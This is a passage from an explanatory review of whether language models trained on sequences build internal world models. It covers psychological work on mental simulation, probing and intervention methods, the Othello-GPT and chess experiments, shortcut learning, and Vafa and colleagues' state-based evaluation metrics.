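# Spatial and physical simulation in language models, and whether training on text produces world models

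## World models, mental simulation and how both are tested

Language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text. Many can answer questions about things that text only describes, such as where the pieces stand on a board, which of two cities lies further north, what a shape looks like after it is rotated, or whether a stack of blocks will fall. Researchers disagree about how the models do this. Some hold that training on text has produced world models, which are internal representations of the situations the text describes. Others attribute the success to a large number of local shortcuts. A third group argues that models cannot learn physical simulation from text at all.

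To illustrate the difference, suppose a walker faces north and takes three steps, then turns right and takes three steps, three times over. One way to work out where the walker ends up is to keep a record of position and heading and update it after every instruction. Another is to notice that four equal legs joined by right turns make a square, which ends where it began. Both methods correctly put the walker back at the start, so someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which was used. If the last leg is five steps instead, the record still gives the correct answer, two steps west of the start, but the rule about squares no longer applies and gives the wrong one.

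Position and heading are the *state* of this situation, the facts that determine what can happen next. The rule about squares is a *heuristic* because it works in many cases without representing the whole state. Psychologists were asking whether people rely on state or on heuristics long before researchers could ask the same about language models.

### Simulation in people

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and still much-cited answer in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He argued that reasoning about an event takes three steps: a person translates the event into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. Craik's favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like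 the sea. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies to follow the height of the tide. Craik counted it as a model because it shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter. He proposed that brains carry a "small-scale model" of reality, on which an animal or a person can try out actions before taking them. He added that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. The same goes for language models, so a few wrong answers don't show that a network has no model of the situation.

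Craik had little evidence from the nervous system. Shepard and Metzler reported a famous behavioural result in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings, each of an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two drawings showed the same object at different angles; in the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". Shepard and Metzler used mirror images so that subjects could not identify a "different" pair by spotting a distinctive feature.

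For the "same" pairs, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, a rate of roughly 60° a second. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the plane of the page, although they change the drawing in a much more complicated way. The subjects reported imagining one object turning until it matched the other. Such reports are weak evidence on their own, but the timings fit them well. If the subjects had checked the objects against a list of features instead, there would be no obvious reason for larger angles to take longer. The experiment is the standard example of *mental simulation*, working out an outcome by stepping an internal model forward, though psychologists have long disputed whether the images involved are picture-like.

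Physical prediction also involves forces, hidden weights and uncertainty. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people run something like a video game's physics engine, the software that computes how objects fall and collide. In their model, the engine simulates the scene several times in short time steps, using a slightly different guess in each run about where the objects are and what might nudge them. The person's judgment is an average over the runs.

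In their first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 towers of ten blocks was to fall. The noisy simulation matched the average ratings with a correlation of 0.92. An exact simulation, with no uncertainty about the blocks' positions, reached only 0.64. The exact simulation misjudged people's response to one tower that stood but was so delicately balanced that almost any small error in its perceived position would make it fall in a simulation. People rated it among the least stable. Rules based on visible features, such as the tower's height, also predicted the ratings less well than the noisy simulation. The 0.92 is partly a result of fitting, because the researchers chose the amount of noise that best matched the ratings. But they kept the same settings for a second experiment, on the direction of the fall, and the simulation came within 45° of people's average answer for 89%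 of the towers. The spread of the answers suggested that people ran only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

Not everyone accepts this account. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023) points out that people consistently overestimate how much an object's mass affects the speed of its fall, even for real objects that they can handle. A decent mental physics engine informed by everyday experience should not make that mistake. Rules could also explain people's physical reasoning, according to *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), provided that they cover general physical behaviour and not just single scenarios. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) describes the debate over how far people rely on simulation as still open. Battaglia and colleagues themselves found signs that people fall back on heuristics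 when a simulation would take too long. People therefore probably combine simulation with other methods, and it would be odd to require a language model to use simulation alone.

### What happens inside a language model

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes new lists from the ones it receives and passes them to the next layer. The lists passed between layers are the network's *activations*, where a researcher would look for a record of the walker's position. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

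Language models are trained by *next-token prediction*. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next in the text, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, to make that token more probable. The same procedure works on other sequences, such as the moves of a board game or the coordinates of a planet. It doesn't explicitly train the network to track positions or headings. If a network learns to track them, it does so because this helps it predict the next token.

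A *text-only model* learns from text alone. A *multimodal model* also learns from images or video, which other software first converts into the same kind of number lists used for text. Many recent models write *reasoning tokens*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. For the walker, that text might list the position after each turn, so part of the record would be in the text instead of the activations. Shepard and Metzler's method of timing responses doesn't carry over directly to such systems, because a standard network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each new token, however hard the question is, so researchers have to look for other signs of simulation.

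### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls it one of the "most overloaded" terms in AI, since people apply it to video generators, physics engines and language models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. A workable definition for studying what training on text produces is a mapping from inputs to states, together with rules for how states change.

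Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define the first part mathematically in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They use a set of possible states, Φ, and a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For the walker, x is the description of a walk, and φ(x) is a position and a heading. States are useful because many different descriptions lead to the same state, and a question about what happens next has the same answer for all of them.

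The second part is a transition function T, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. A simulation applies T repeatedly. For example, the walker's state can be written as steps east, steps north, and heading. The walk starts at (0, 0, north). The action "take three steps" leads to (0, 3, north), and "turn right" then leads to (0, 3, east).

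*From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that any standard language model satisfies this loose definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. This is correct, but it doesn't show whether a model tracks the walker's position, because two descriptions that end at the same spot count as different states.

A stricter version comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They cut the network at a middle layer and ask whether some *simple* function turns the activations there into a simple summary of the real situation. Simplicity matters because a complicated function could work out the walker's position by itself, from any activations that still contained the text. They add two conditions:

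- The world model must be *learned*: no equally simple function should recover the same summary from the raw input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain some rough geography, for example, so finding geography in the activations need not mean that the network worked it out.
- It must be *emergent*, meaning that the task does not simply ask for it. A network that someone trains to report headings will represent headings, and nobody should be surprised.

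Under this definition, accurate predictions alone don't show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. It would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Their criteria cover only the state and leave the rules of change for later work, so finding a representation that meets them doesn't show that a network also models how the state changes. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* uses the solar system to illustrate a scale of models by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map represents the state by showing where the planets are. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen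 to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier.

Claims that a network "has a world model" also differ in strength:

- **Weak sense:** the state can be read from the activations.
- **Middle sense:** the network uses that state to produce its output.
- **Strong sense:** the state also supports tasks that the network did not train on. A record of the walker's position would serve to find the shortest way home, even if every training question had asked only about the end point.

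A good deal of the quarrelling comes from people who offer evidence for the weak sense and readers who hear the strong one.

### Probes

Researchers test the weak sense with a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations of an already trained network. In the walker's case, a researcher would feed in thousands of described walks and record the activations from one layer at the end of each, along with the true heading. The researcher would then train the probe to predict the heading from the activations and score it on new walks. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. A high score means the heading is present at that layer in an easily readable form.

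*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects many of the ways a high score can mislead. Probes recover a surprising amount even from networks with random weights, so a score means little unless it is compared with the score from such a network. The probe may also have memorised its training examples. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave probes a second task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising, and subtracted the second score from the first. We learn very little about the network from a probe that gets 95% on real headings and 90% on random labels. Linear probes tended to do well on this check and more complex ones badly, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

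Low scores are also hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. Suppose a network keeps a running count of right turns minus left turns. The count determines the heading, but the heading repeats every four turns, so a linear probe for north, east, south and west would do badly on long walks. The researcher has to choose in advance what to look for, and a probe can fail because the network encodes the same information in a different form.

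The most serious limit of probing is that a state a probe can read may play no part in producing the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, researchers trained networks on data in which a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available and used information as well established. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, go further, saying that probing alone generally gives no actionable understanding of a network's mechanism.

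### Interventions

A researcher can test whether a network uses a state it encodes through an *intervention*, which means editing the activations while the network runs. If the activations encode that the walker faces north, the researcher edits them to encode east and leaves the text unchanged. If the network uses the encoded direction, it should now give the end point of a walker who had been facing east.

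Li and colleagues discuss a well-known example from 2017, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value followed the reviewer's mood. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. This is evidence for the middle sense, though for a very small piece of a world, because mood alone does not determine the next character.

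Other interventions delete information instead of swapping it, with mixed results. Belinkov's review describes one group that used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a network's activations, which made the network better at matching verbs to subjects in sentences designed to test this. Another group removed properties such as parts of speech and found that a property could be easy to read from the activations and still matter little to the network's predictions. High probe accuracy therefore does not reliably predict the result of an intervention.

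Interventions also have problems. An edit can produce activations that no real text would produce, so the network's behaviour afterwards may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Barez and colleagues raise this worry about copying activations from one prompt into another, and it seems to apply to large edits in general. An edit that has no effect also proves little, because later layers may read the state from several places, and a change at one layer would then leave other copies intact. Li and colleagues warn that an effective intervention may have to change several layers at once. A successful edit is evidence only about the inputs that the researcher tried. A general-purpose network may track state in one kind of text and not in another, which Li and colleagues call having a *local* world model. They suspect that such networks have no world models more general than this.

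### Behaviour on altered and new tasks

The remaining kind of test examines only the network's answers. Ordinary test scores are not enough, as the example of the walker's square showed. They can also reflect memorized training data. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4, a 2023 model, did much worse than reported on programming problems that were not in its training data.

A better test changes the problem in a way that should affect a system relying on a heuristic but not one that tracks the state. Mitchell describes a system that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bats a ball against bricks. When researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, the system's performance collapsed, because what it had learned was tied to particular patterns on the screen. Developmental psychologists use a related method with infants, who tend to look longer at physically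 impossible events, and researchers have adapted it to machines.

Tests of the strong sense use a new task rather than an altered version of the old one. Vafa and colleagues give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task that depends on the same states, then examine how it extrapolates to the rest. If the network works from the postulated states, it should treat two inputs alike whenever they share a state, however different they look. Probes cannot test this, because several different summaries may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the network relies on in a new task.

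Behaviour alone still doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A large enough set of heuristics could pass any fixed list of altered problems, so a pass counts for more when the problems are far from the training data. Failures are ambiguous too. People who can add still make mistakes in long sums, and Millière and Buckner argue that some errors by language models may also come from limits on performance rather than a missing ability. A network that loses track of the walker's position after two hundred turns may have tracked it properly for the first fifty. It may also have used heuristics alongside a partial world model. Li and colleagues think many networks may do this, and they cite as an example a network trained on moves of the board game Othello.

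## The case that predicting sequences builds a model of the world

The Othello network, the most cited evidence that training on sequences can produce world models, was built to test an argument about prediction. Every sequence comes from some process, and what the process does next depends on its state. A network that represents the state can predict many different sequences with one set of rules, while a network without that representation has to learn separately what follows each kind of history. Training rewards better predictions, so it should push the network towards representing the state wherever doing so improves predictions enough.

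In a board game, keeping track of the board takes less memory than storing sequences of moves. The legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, and different orders of play often lead to the same board. Someone who keeps track of the board needs only the rules to work out the legal moves. A table of move sequences would need an entry for every way of reaching every position, and even a simple game like Othello has far too many of those to store.

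Kenneth Li, who led the Othello-GPT experiment, concludes in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, that such networks are "developing world models and relying on the world model to generate sequences". Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, writes in an influential follow-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the network "learned to model the underlying process that generated that data". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, calls the work a "compelling demonstration that LLMs [large language models] build world models" in *Does AI Understand the World?*

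However, this argument has a gap, because a network trained to predict the next token needs to distinguish only those states that lead to different next tokens. If two board positions allow the same moves, the network can ignore the difference between them, even though that difference may matter three moves later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proves that a network's activations must contain everything relevant to the future if they meet two conditions. The activations at each step must suffice to predict the next token, and the activations and that token together must suffice to predict the next activations. Repeating these two predictions then gives the rest of the sequence from the first set of activations. Ordinary training directly rewards only the first condition.

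Networks may still learn more of the state than the next token requires. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines why the Othello network represents squares that have no effect on the next legal moves, and attributes this to two causes. The network computes some things early because they help with later moves, and it uses the same machinery at every move, even when part of the result is of no use. Neither cause guarantees that the network represents the whole board, so researchers have to test whether it does.

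### The Othello experiment

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello because its rules are simple but it has too many possible games to memorize. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs then change colour.

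The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on E4 and D5. If Black opens on E3, the white disc on E4 lies between two black ones and turns black. White replies on D3, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. White now has discs on D3, D4 and D5, and Black has discs on E3, E4 and E5. Black's legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6.

The network, called Othello-GPT, receives this game only as the list "E3, D3". Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that the tokens name squares, that C4 is next to D4, or that discs exist and change colour. Li and colleagues trained the network from random weights to predict the next move in 20 million games. The moves were legal but otherwise random, so there was no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the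 same probability. The trained network comes close to this. In the games Nanda examined, it gave each legal move a probability of about one in seven, and illegal moves about one in 60,000.

On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from training. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on games that were not in its training data. Some boards in those games can also arise from other openings, but this doesn't help a network that has memorized lists of moves, because its input doesn't include the board.

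Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. These probes had two layers, which let them combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. The best set of probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probes misclassified 26.2% when trained on a network with random weights. That is still much better than guessing at random among the three answers, partly because always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, and partly because a random network's activations still contain some information about which moves occurred.

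### Flipping a disc inside the network

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations. In the game above, for example, a researcher could flip the disc on E4 from black to white inside the network, while the input remains "E3, D3". With E4 white, Black has only two legal moves, C3 and C5. The intervention works as follows:

1. The network processes the moves, and the probes read the board from the activations at the last move.
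2. At the fourth of the network's eight layers, the researcher changes these activations in small steps until the probe for E4 reports white. The method is gradient descent, the same one that trains networks, but here it adjusts the activations and leaves all the weights alone.
3. The network computes the next layer from the edited activations. This partly undoes the edit, because the network also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves. The researcher therefore edits the new layer too, and continues in this way to the last one.
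4. The researcher compares the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, taking as many predictions as there are legal moves. The score is the number of illegal moves included plus the number of legal moves left out.

If the network uses the board that the probes read, it should now predict C3 and C5. If it doesn't, C2, C4 and C6 should remain about as likely as before.

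Li and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The edited board in the example is unreachable, since no legal game puts discs on those six squares and leaves E4 white. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the unedited predictions scored against the same edited boards. The unreachable boards are the harder test of the rival explanation, that the network has only learned which moves tend to follow which, because no game in the training data leads to such a board and there are no statistics about what comes next. The likeliest explanation is that the later layers apply something close to the rules of Othello to whatever board the earlier layers supply.

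Li's essay in The Gradient explains the logic with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. One player finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current board. When the players rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This makes it hard to argue that the crow merely repeats common sequences.

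The same kind of edit shows which squares matter for a given prediction. Li and colleagues flipped the discs one at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell. The squares with a large effect were almost always those that make the move legal, namely the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. In a second network, which they trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because strong players consider more than whether a move is legal.

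### Why linear probes failed at first

Linear probes did much worse than two-layer ones. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. The two-layer probes might therefore have been computing the board state themselves, perhaps from a compressed list of the moves. Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this is why the first Othello results did not impress her.

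Nanda also distrusted the more powerful methods and expected the representation to be simpler. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the two-layer probes were doing some computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

Olah turned out to be right. Nanda noticed that some of the network's units were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colours when it was White's turn. The network plays both sides, and the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped. It therefore represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than directly representing its colour.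 The table shows the earlier short game under both labellings.

| Square | Colour after E3 | Colour after D3 | Label after E3 (White to move) | Label after D3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | empty | white | empty | yours |
| D4 | black | white | yours | yours |
| D5 | white | white | mine | yours |
| E3 | black | black | yours | mine |
| E4 | black | black | yours | mine |
| E5 | black | black | yours | mine |

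The disc on E5 stays black but changes from "yours" to "mine" because the turn has passed to Black. The disc on D4 changes colour but stays "yours". A probe for colour must give the same answer for E5 after each move, even though the network's representation of that square has reversed.

No linear probe can reliably tell black discs from white ones if the activations encode each disc as "mine" or "yours", even if they also show whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *p* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when *m* and *p* are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe computes *am* + *bp* + *c* with fixed weights and answers "black" if the result is positive. Classifying both kinds of black disc correctly requires *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. Classifying both kinds of white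 disc correctly requires *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which gives *c* < 0, a contradiction. A two-layer probe can compare *m* with *p*, and Nanda suspects that the original probes did this. So the objection was partly correct, but the probes probably computed only this small step and not the whole board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that with the new labels, the accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%. Interventions also became simpler. To flip a disc, they added a fixed direction for that square to the activations at each layer, with no gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for the unedited predictions. To remove a disc, they added the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02 errors.

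Others have confirmed the finding. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu obtained almost the same accuracy in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They found that linear probes worked even on a single-layer network, although deeper networks used the board more in their predictions. Mitchell and her collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed, and she changed her mind about how impressive it was.

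A weaker form of the objection is that a probe might score well without any information about flips, because the list of moves shows which squares hold discs and the order of the moves shows who placed most of them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a baseline that predicts the board as if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. A linear probe can therefore read most of the effects of flipping from the activations.

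*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection, which its author could not refute. In most positions, the legal moves reveal much of the board. Any network that predicts legal moves must represent them, so the probes might be inferring the board from those moves. An edit would then only replace one set of legal moves with another.

Nanda and colleagues' experiments answer much of this objection. In the first half of the game, the complete board can usually be read from an earlier layer than the correct moves can, which could not happen if the probes depended on the moves. Their edits are also hard to explain as changes to a list of moves, because they add the same direction for a given square in every game, while the moves that become legal or illegal depend on the rest of the board. The network still has to work out which moves those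 are. The objection is stronger for the second half of the game, when the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the board can. Few squares are empty by then, and the network may be able to find legal moves by simpler means. But editing the board representation still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 in this half, so the network was still using it.

### Chess

Earlier work on chess inspired the Othello experiment. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network tracks the board, without using a probe. They trained the network on games written as the start and end squares of each move, so "f1b5" means the piece on f1 moves to b5. They could then give it a game followed by only the start square of the next move, and see which end square it predicted.

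In one example, the chess game so far is e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6, and the next token is "f1". The network must predict where the piece on that square moves. The piece is a bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, since bishops move diagonally. If it predicts g2, it may have failed to track the pawn there. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games that were not in the training data. The network chose a legal end square 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000 games, compared with 74% after training on 15,000.

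Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version of the network on games in which a letter for the type of piece occasionally appeared before a move. Given a new game and the letter N, for knight, this network should output a square from which a knight can move. It output a correct square for the requested piece at least 99.6% of the time. These tests use only the network's ordinary predictions, so the results can't be attributed to a probe. However, they don't show where in the network the information is, or whether it takes the form of a board.

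Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined the internal representations of networks trained on chess games. He also wanted to find out whether a clear representation of the board depends on huge numbers of random games, as the Othello-GPT results had left in doubt. The version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and even their two-layer probes were wrong about at least 9.4% of its squares. Karvonen suspected that about 130,000 games were too few, so he trained networks to predict the text of 16 million human games played online, one character at a time.

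Karvonen's larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 of the games he checked had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not copying. Linear probes classified each square into one of 13 possibilities with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. As in the Othello work, he used separate probes for White's and Black's turns.

For the intervention, he found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations. He then checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Only about 41% were legal without the edit, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece, compared with 92% with the edit. Deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct to the probes, but the result is still strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board.

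Unlike random games, Karvonen's games came from real players of varying skill, so he could test whether the model represented that skill. Strong and weak players often make different moves on the same board, so estimating the players' skill should help predict their moves. Linear probes distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed the average difference between the activations for strong and weak players and added it to the activations during play.

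The effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves. The network normally won only 16.7% of these games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. A plausible reason is that random moves look like the work of poor players, so the network predicts more poor moves. With the added signal for high skill, it won 43.2%. This fits the argument from prediction, because the network had learned about the players as well as the board.

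Other network designs give similar results. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of various designs and sizes on Othello moves and compared the models' representations with the board, using methods from research on matching words between two languages. In some cases, these methods matched moves to the right places on the board with up to 99% accuracy, without any examples of correct matches. This makes it less likely that the board representation comes from training the probe rather than from the model itself. However, this is mainly evidence about the board's layout, because a network could represent where the squares are without tracking which discs are on them.

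### From games to ordinary text

These experiments show that a network trained on next-token prediction can learn to represent a state that never appears in its data, and can use that representation to predict. This is good evidence for a world model in the middle sense, and it refutes the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface patterns. The evidence that networks simulate events step by step is weaker. A person following an Othello game would update the board after each move, but a network of the standard design computes the board for every move in parallel, in a fixed number of layers. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs have just flipped, which looks like part of an update, but the network can't apply such updates one after another for a whole game. In chess, Toshniwal and colleagues found that predictions got worse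 when the network could look back only 50 tokens, even though the current position contains nearly everything a player needs.

Some people extend the findings about games directly to language. Ng writes that he has "little doubt that LLMs trained on human text also build world models", because he finds some of their abilities hard to explain otherwise, such as following instructions in other languages after training on English instructions alone. *From Tokens to States* treats Othello-GPT and later findings about places and dates in language models as examples of one general pattern. The argument from prediction applies to text, since what people write depends partly on the situations they describe.

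This argument may apply less strongly to language models than to Othello-GPT. Every prediction in Othello depends on the board, and the network needs no other information. Nanda estimates that Othello-GPT uses about 128 of the 512 numbers in its activations to represent the board. Using such a large share is worthwhile because the network has no other task. A language model also has to predict grammar, facts, style and much more, and most words don't depend on the exact position of any object. Nanda expects language models to form a world model only when it improves prediction considerably and the network is large enough to have room for it.

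Simpler methods are often available too. Nanda points out that a chatbot could play mostly legal chess without representing a board. It could locate a piece by looking up where that piece last moved. Othello has no such easy method for colours, because a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board. We therefore can't infer from success in Othello what a network will learn when a shortcut is good enough.

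Text is also harder to study than a board game, where the researcher can compute the true state after every move and knows exactly what to probe for. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that determine the next sentence of a news report. Li acknowledges in the essay that researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model that a real language model might have. Karvonen notes that chess has none of the ambiguity of natural language. The case for ordinary text therefore has to rest on experiments with models trained on it, such as searches for maps of cities and the dates of events inside those models.

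Even the Othello experiments leave open how the network computes the board. Li and colleagues showed that the network has a usable record of the discs, but it could compute that record with a short general procedure or with many narrow rules. Nanda thought that "a bunch of dumb heuristics would be much cheaper" than a full board, though less accurate. Later studies, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), found many local rules inside the network.

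## The case that models rely on many local shortcuts

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how a network could also predict almost perfectly by combining a very large number of narrow rules, none of which represents the whole situation. Large networks have room for huge collections of such rules, and can behave as if they had a world model until they prove "brittle when encountering sufficiently novel situations". Mitchell guesses that people form more abstract models because human memory is too small and human thinking too slow for that many rules. Large networks have much looser limits, which weakens the argument that training favours world models because tracking the state takes less memory than storing many rules.

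Machine learning models relied on shortcuts long before chatbots. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The network did well on pictures like those in its training data, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because the malignant lesions in their collection more often had a ruler beside them. In another case, from 2019, a language model seemed able to judge whether one sentence implies another, but it relied heavily on how many words the two sentences shared and did far worse on sentences where this didn't help.

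Larger models use less crude shortcuts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They found many units that each follow a simple rule, rather than a general method like column subtraction or a table of memorized answers. One unit, for example, becomes active when the result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more probable. Others have found similar units in Othello-GPT. Disabling the units whose rules fit a given problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other units. All four models read a number like 226 as a single token, so models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

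### Legal moves without a board

If shortcuts can work this well, checking whether a network's next move is legal may not expose them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns. Each disc falls to the lowest free place in its column, and play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if the column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. A game is recorded as a list of column numbers.

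A Connect 4 model that ignores the game so far and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. If each column holds 1,000 discs, it can have any of 1,001 heights, from 0 to 1,000, and it is full only at 1,000. The share of boards on which all seven columns have room is then (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and any guess on those boards is legal. Someone who checked only whether the next move was legal would conclude that the model had almost completely learned the game. With the six rows of ordinary Connect 4, the share is (6/7)⁷, or about 34%, so guessing scores well only when moves are rarely illegal.

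Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the whole system if, after every possible history, it accepts exactly the legal next tokens. This supports the next-move test only when a model passes it perfectly, because a model that falls short by 1% may be missing nearly everything about the state.

### Comparing what can follow

The next-move test fails here because most differences between boards affect which moves are legal only later. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and column 1 has 998 discs on one board and 999 on another, with all other columns empty. Every column is open on both boards, so no single move tells them apart. Two more discs in column 1 are legal only on the first board.

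In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode published a theorem that generalizes this idea to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each token changes the state, such as board games and street maps. Two histories are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations, of any length. According to the theorem, the smallest system that produces exactly the legal sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. Histories that lead to the same state therefore allow the same continuations, and for any two different states, some continuation is legal from only one of them. A researcher can test a model for these states by comparing the continuations it allows, without using a probe.

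Vafa and colleagues turn these two facts into two measures. Both depend on which continuations a model accepts. Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so the researchers count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

*Sequence compression* tests whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. In cumulative Connect-4 with two rows, the histories "1, 1, 2" and "1, 2, 1" both fill column 1 and put one disc in column 2, so they allow the same continuations. A model that treats a column as full only after two consecutive moves in it would correctly reject another 1 after the first history but wrongly accept it after the second, so it would fail on this pair. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them after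 the other history, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

*Sequence distinction* tests whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. In the same small game, "1, 1, 2" fills column 1 and "1, 2, 2" fills column 2, so the continuation "2" is legal after the first history alone. Longer continuations also count, provided that the two histories part ways only at the last move. The measure has two scores:

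- **Recall** is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- **Precision** starts from the continuations on which the model itself separates the two histories, and is the share of them that really are legal after the first and illegal after the second.

A model needs to do well on both compression and recall. A model that guesses columns at random accepts every continuation after every history, so its compression score is perfect but its recall is zero.

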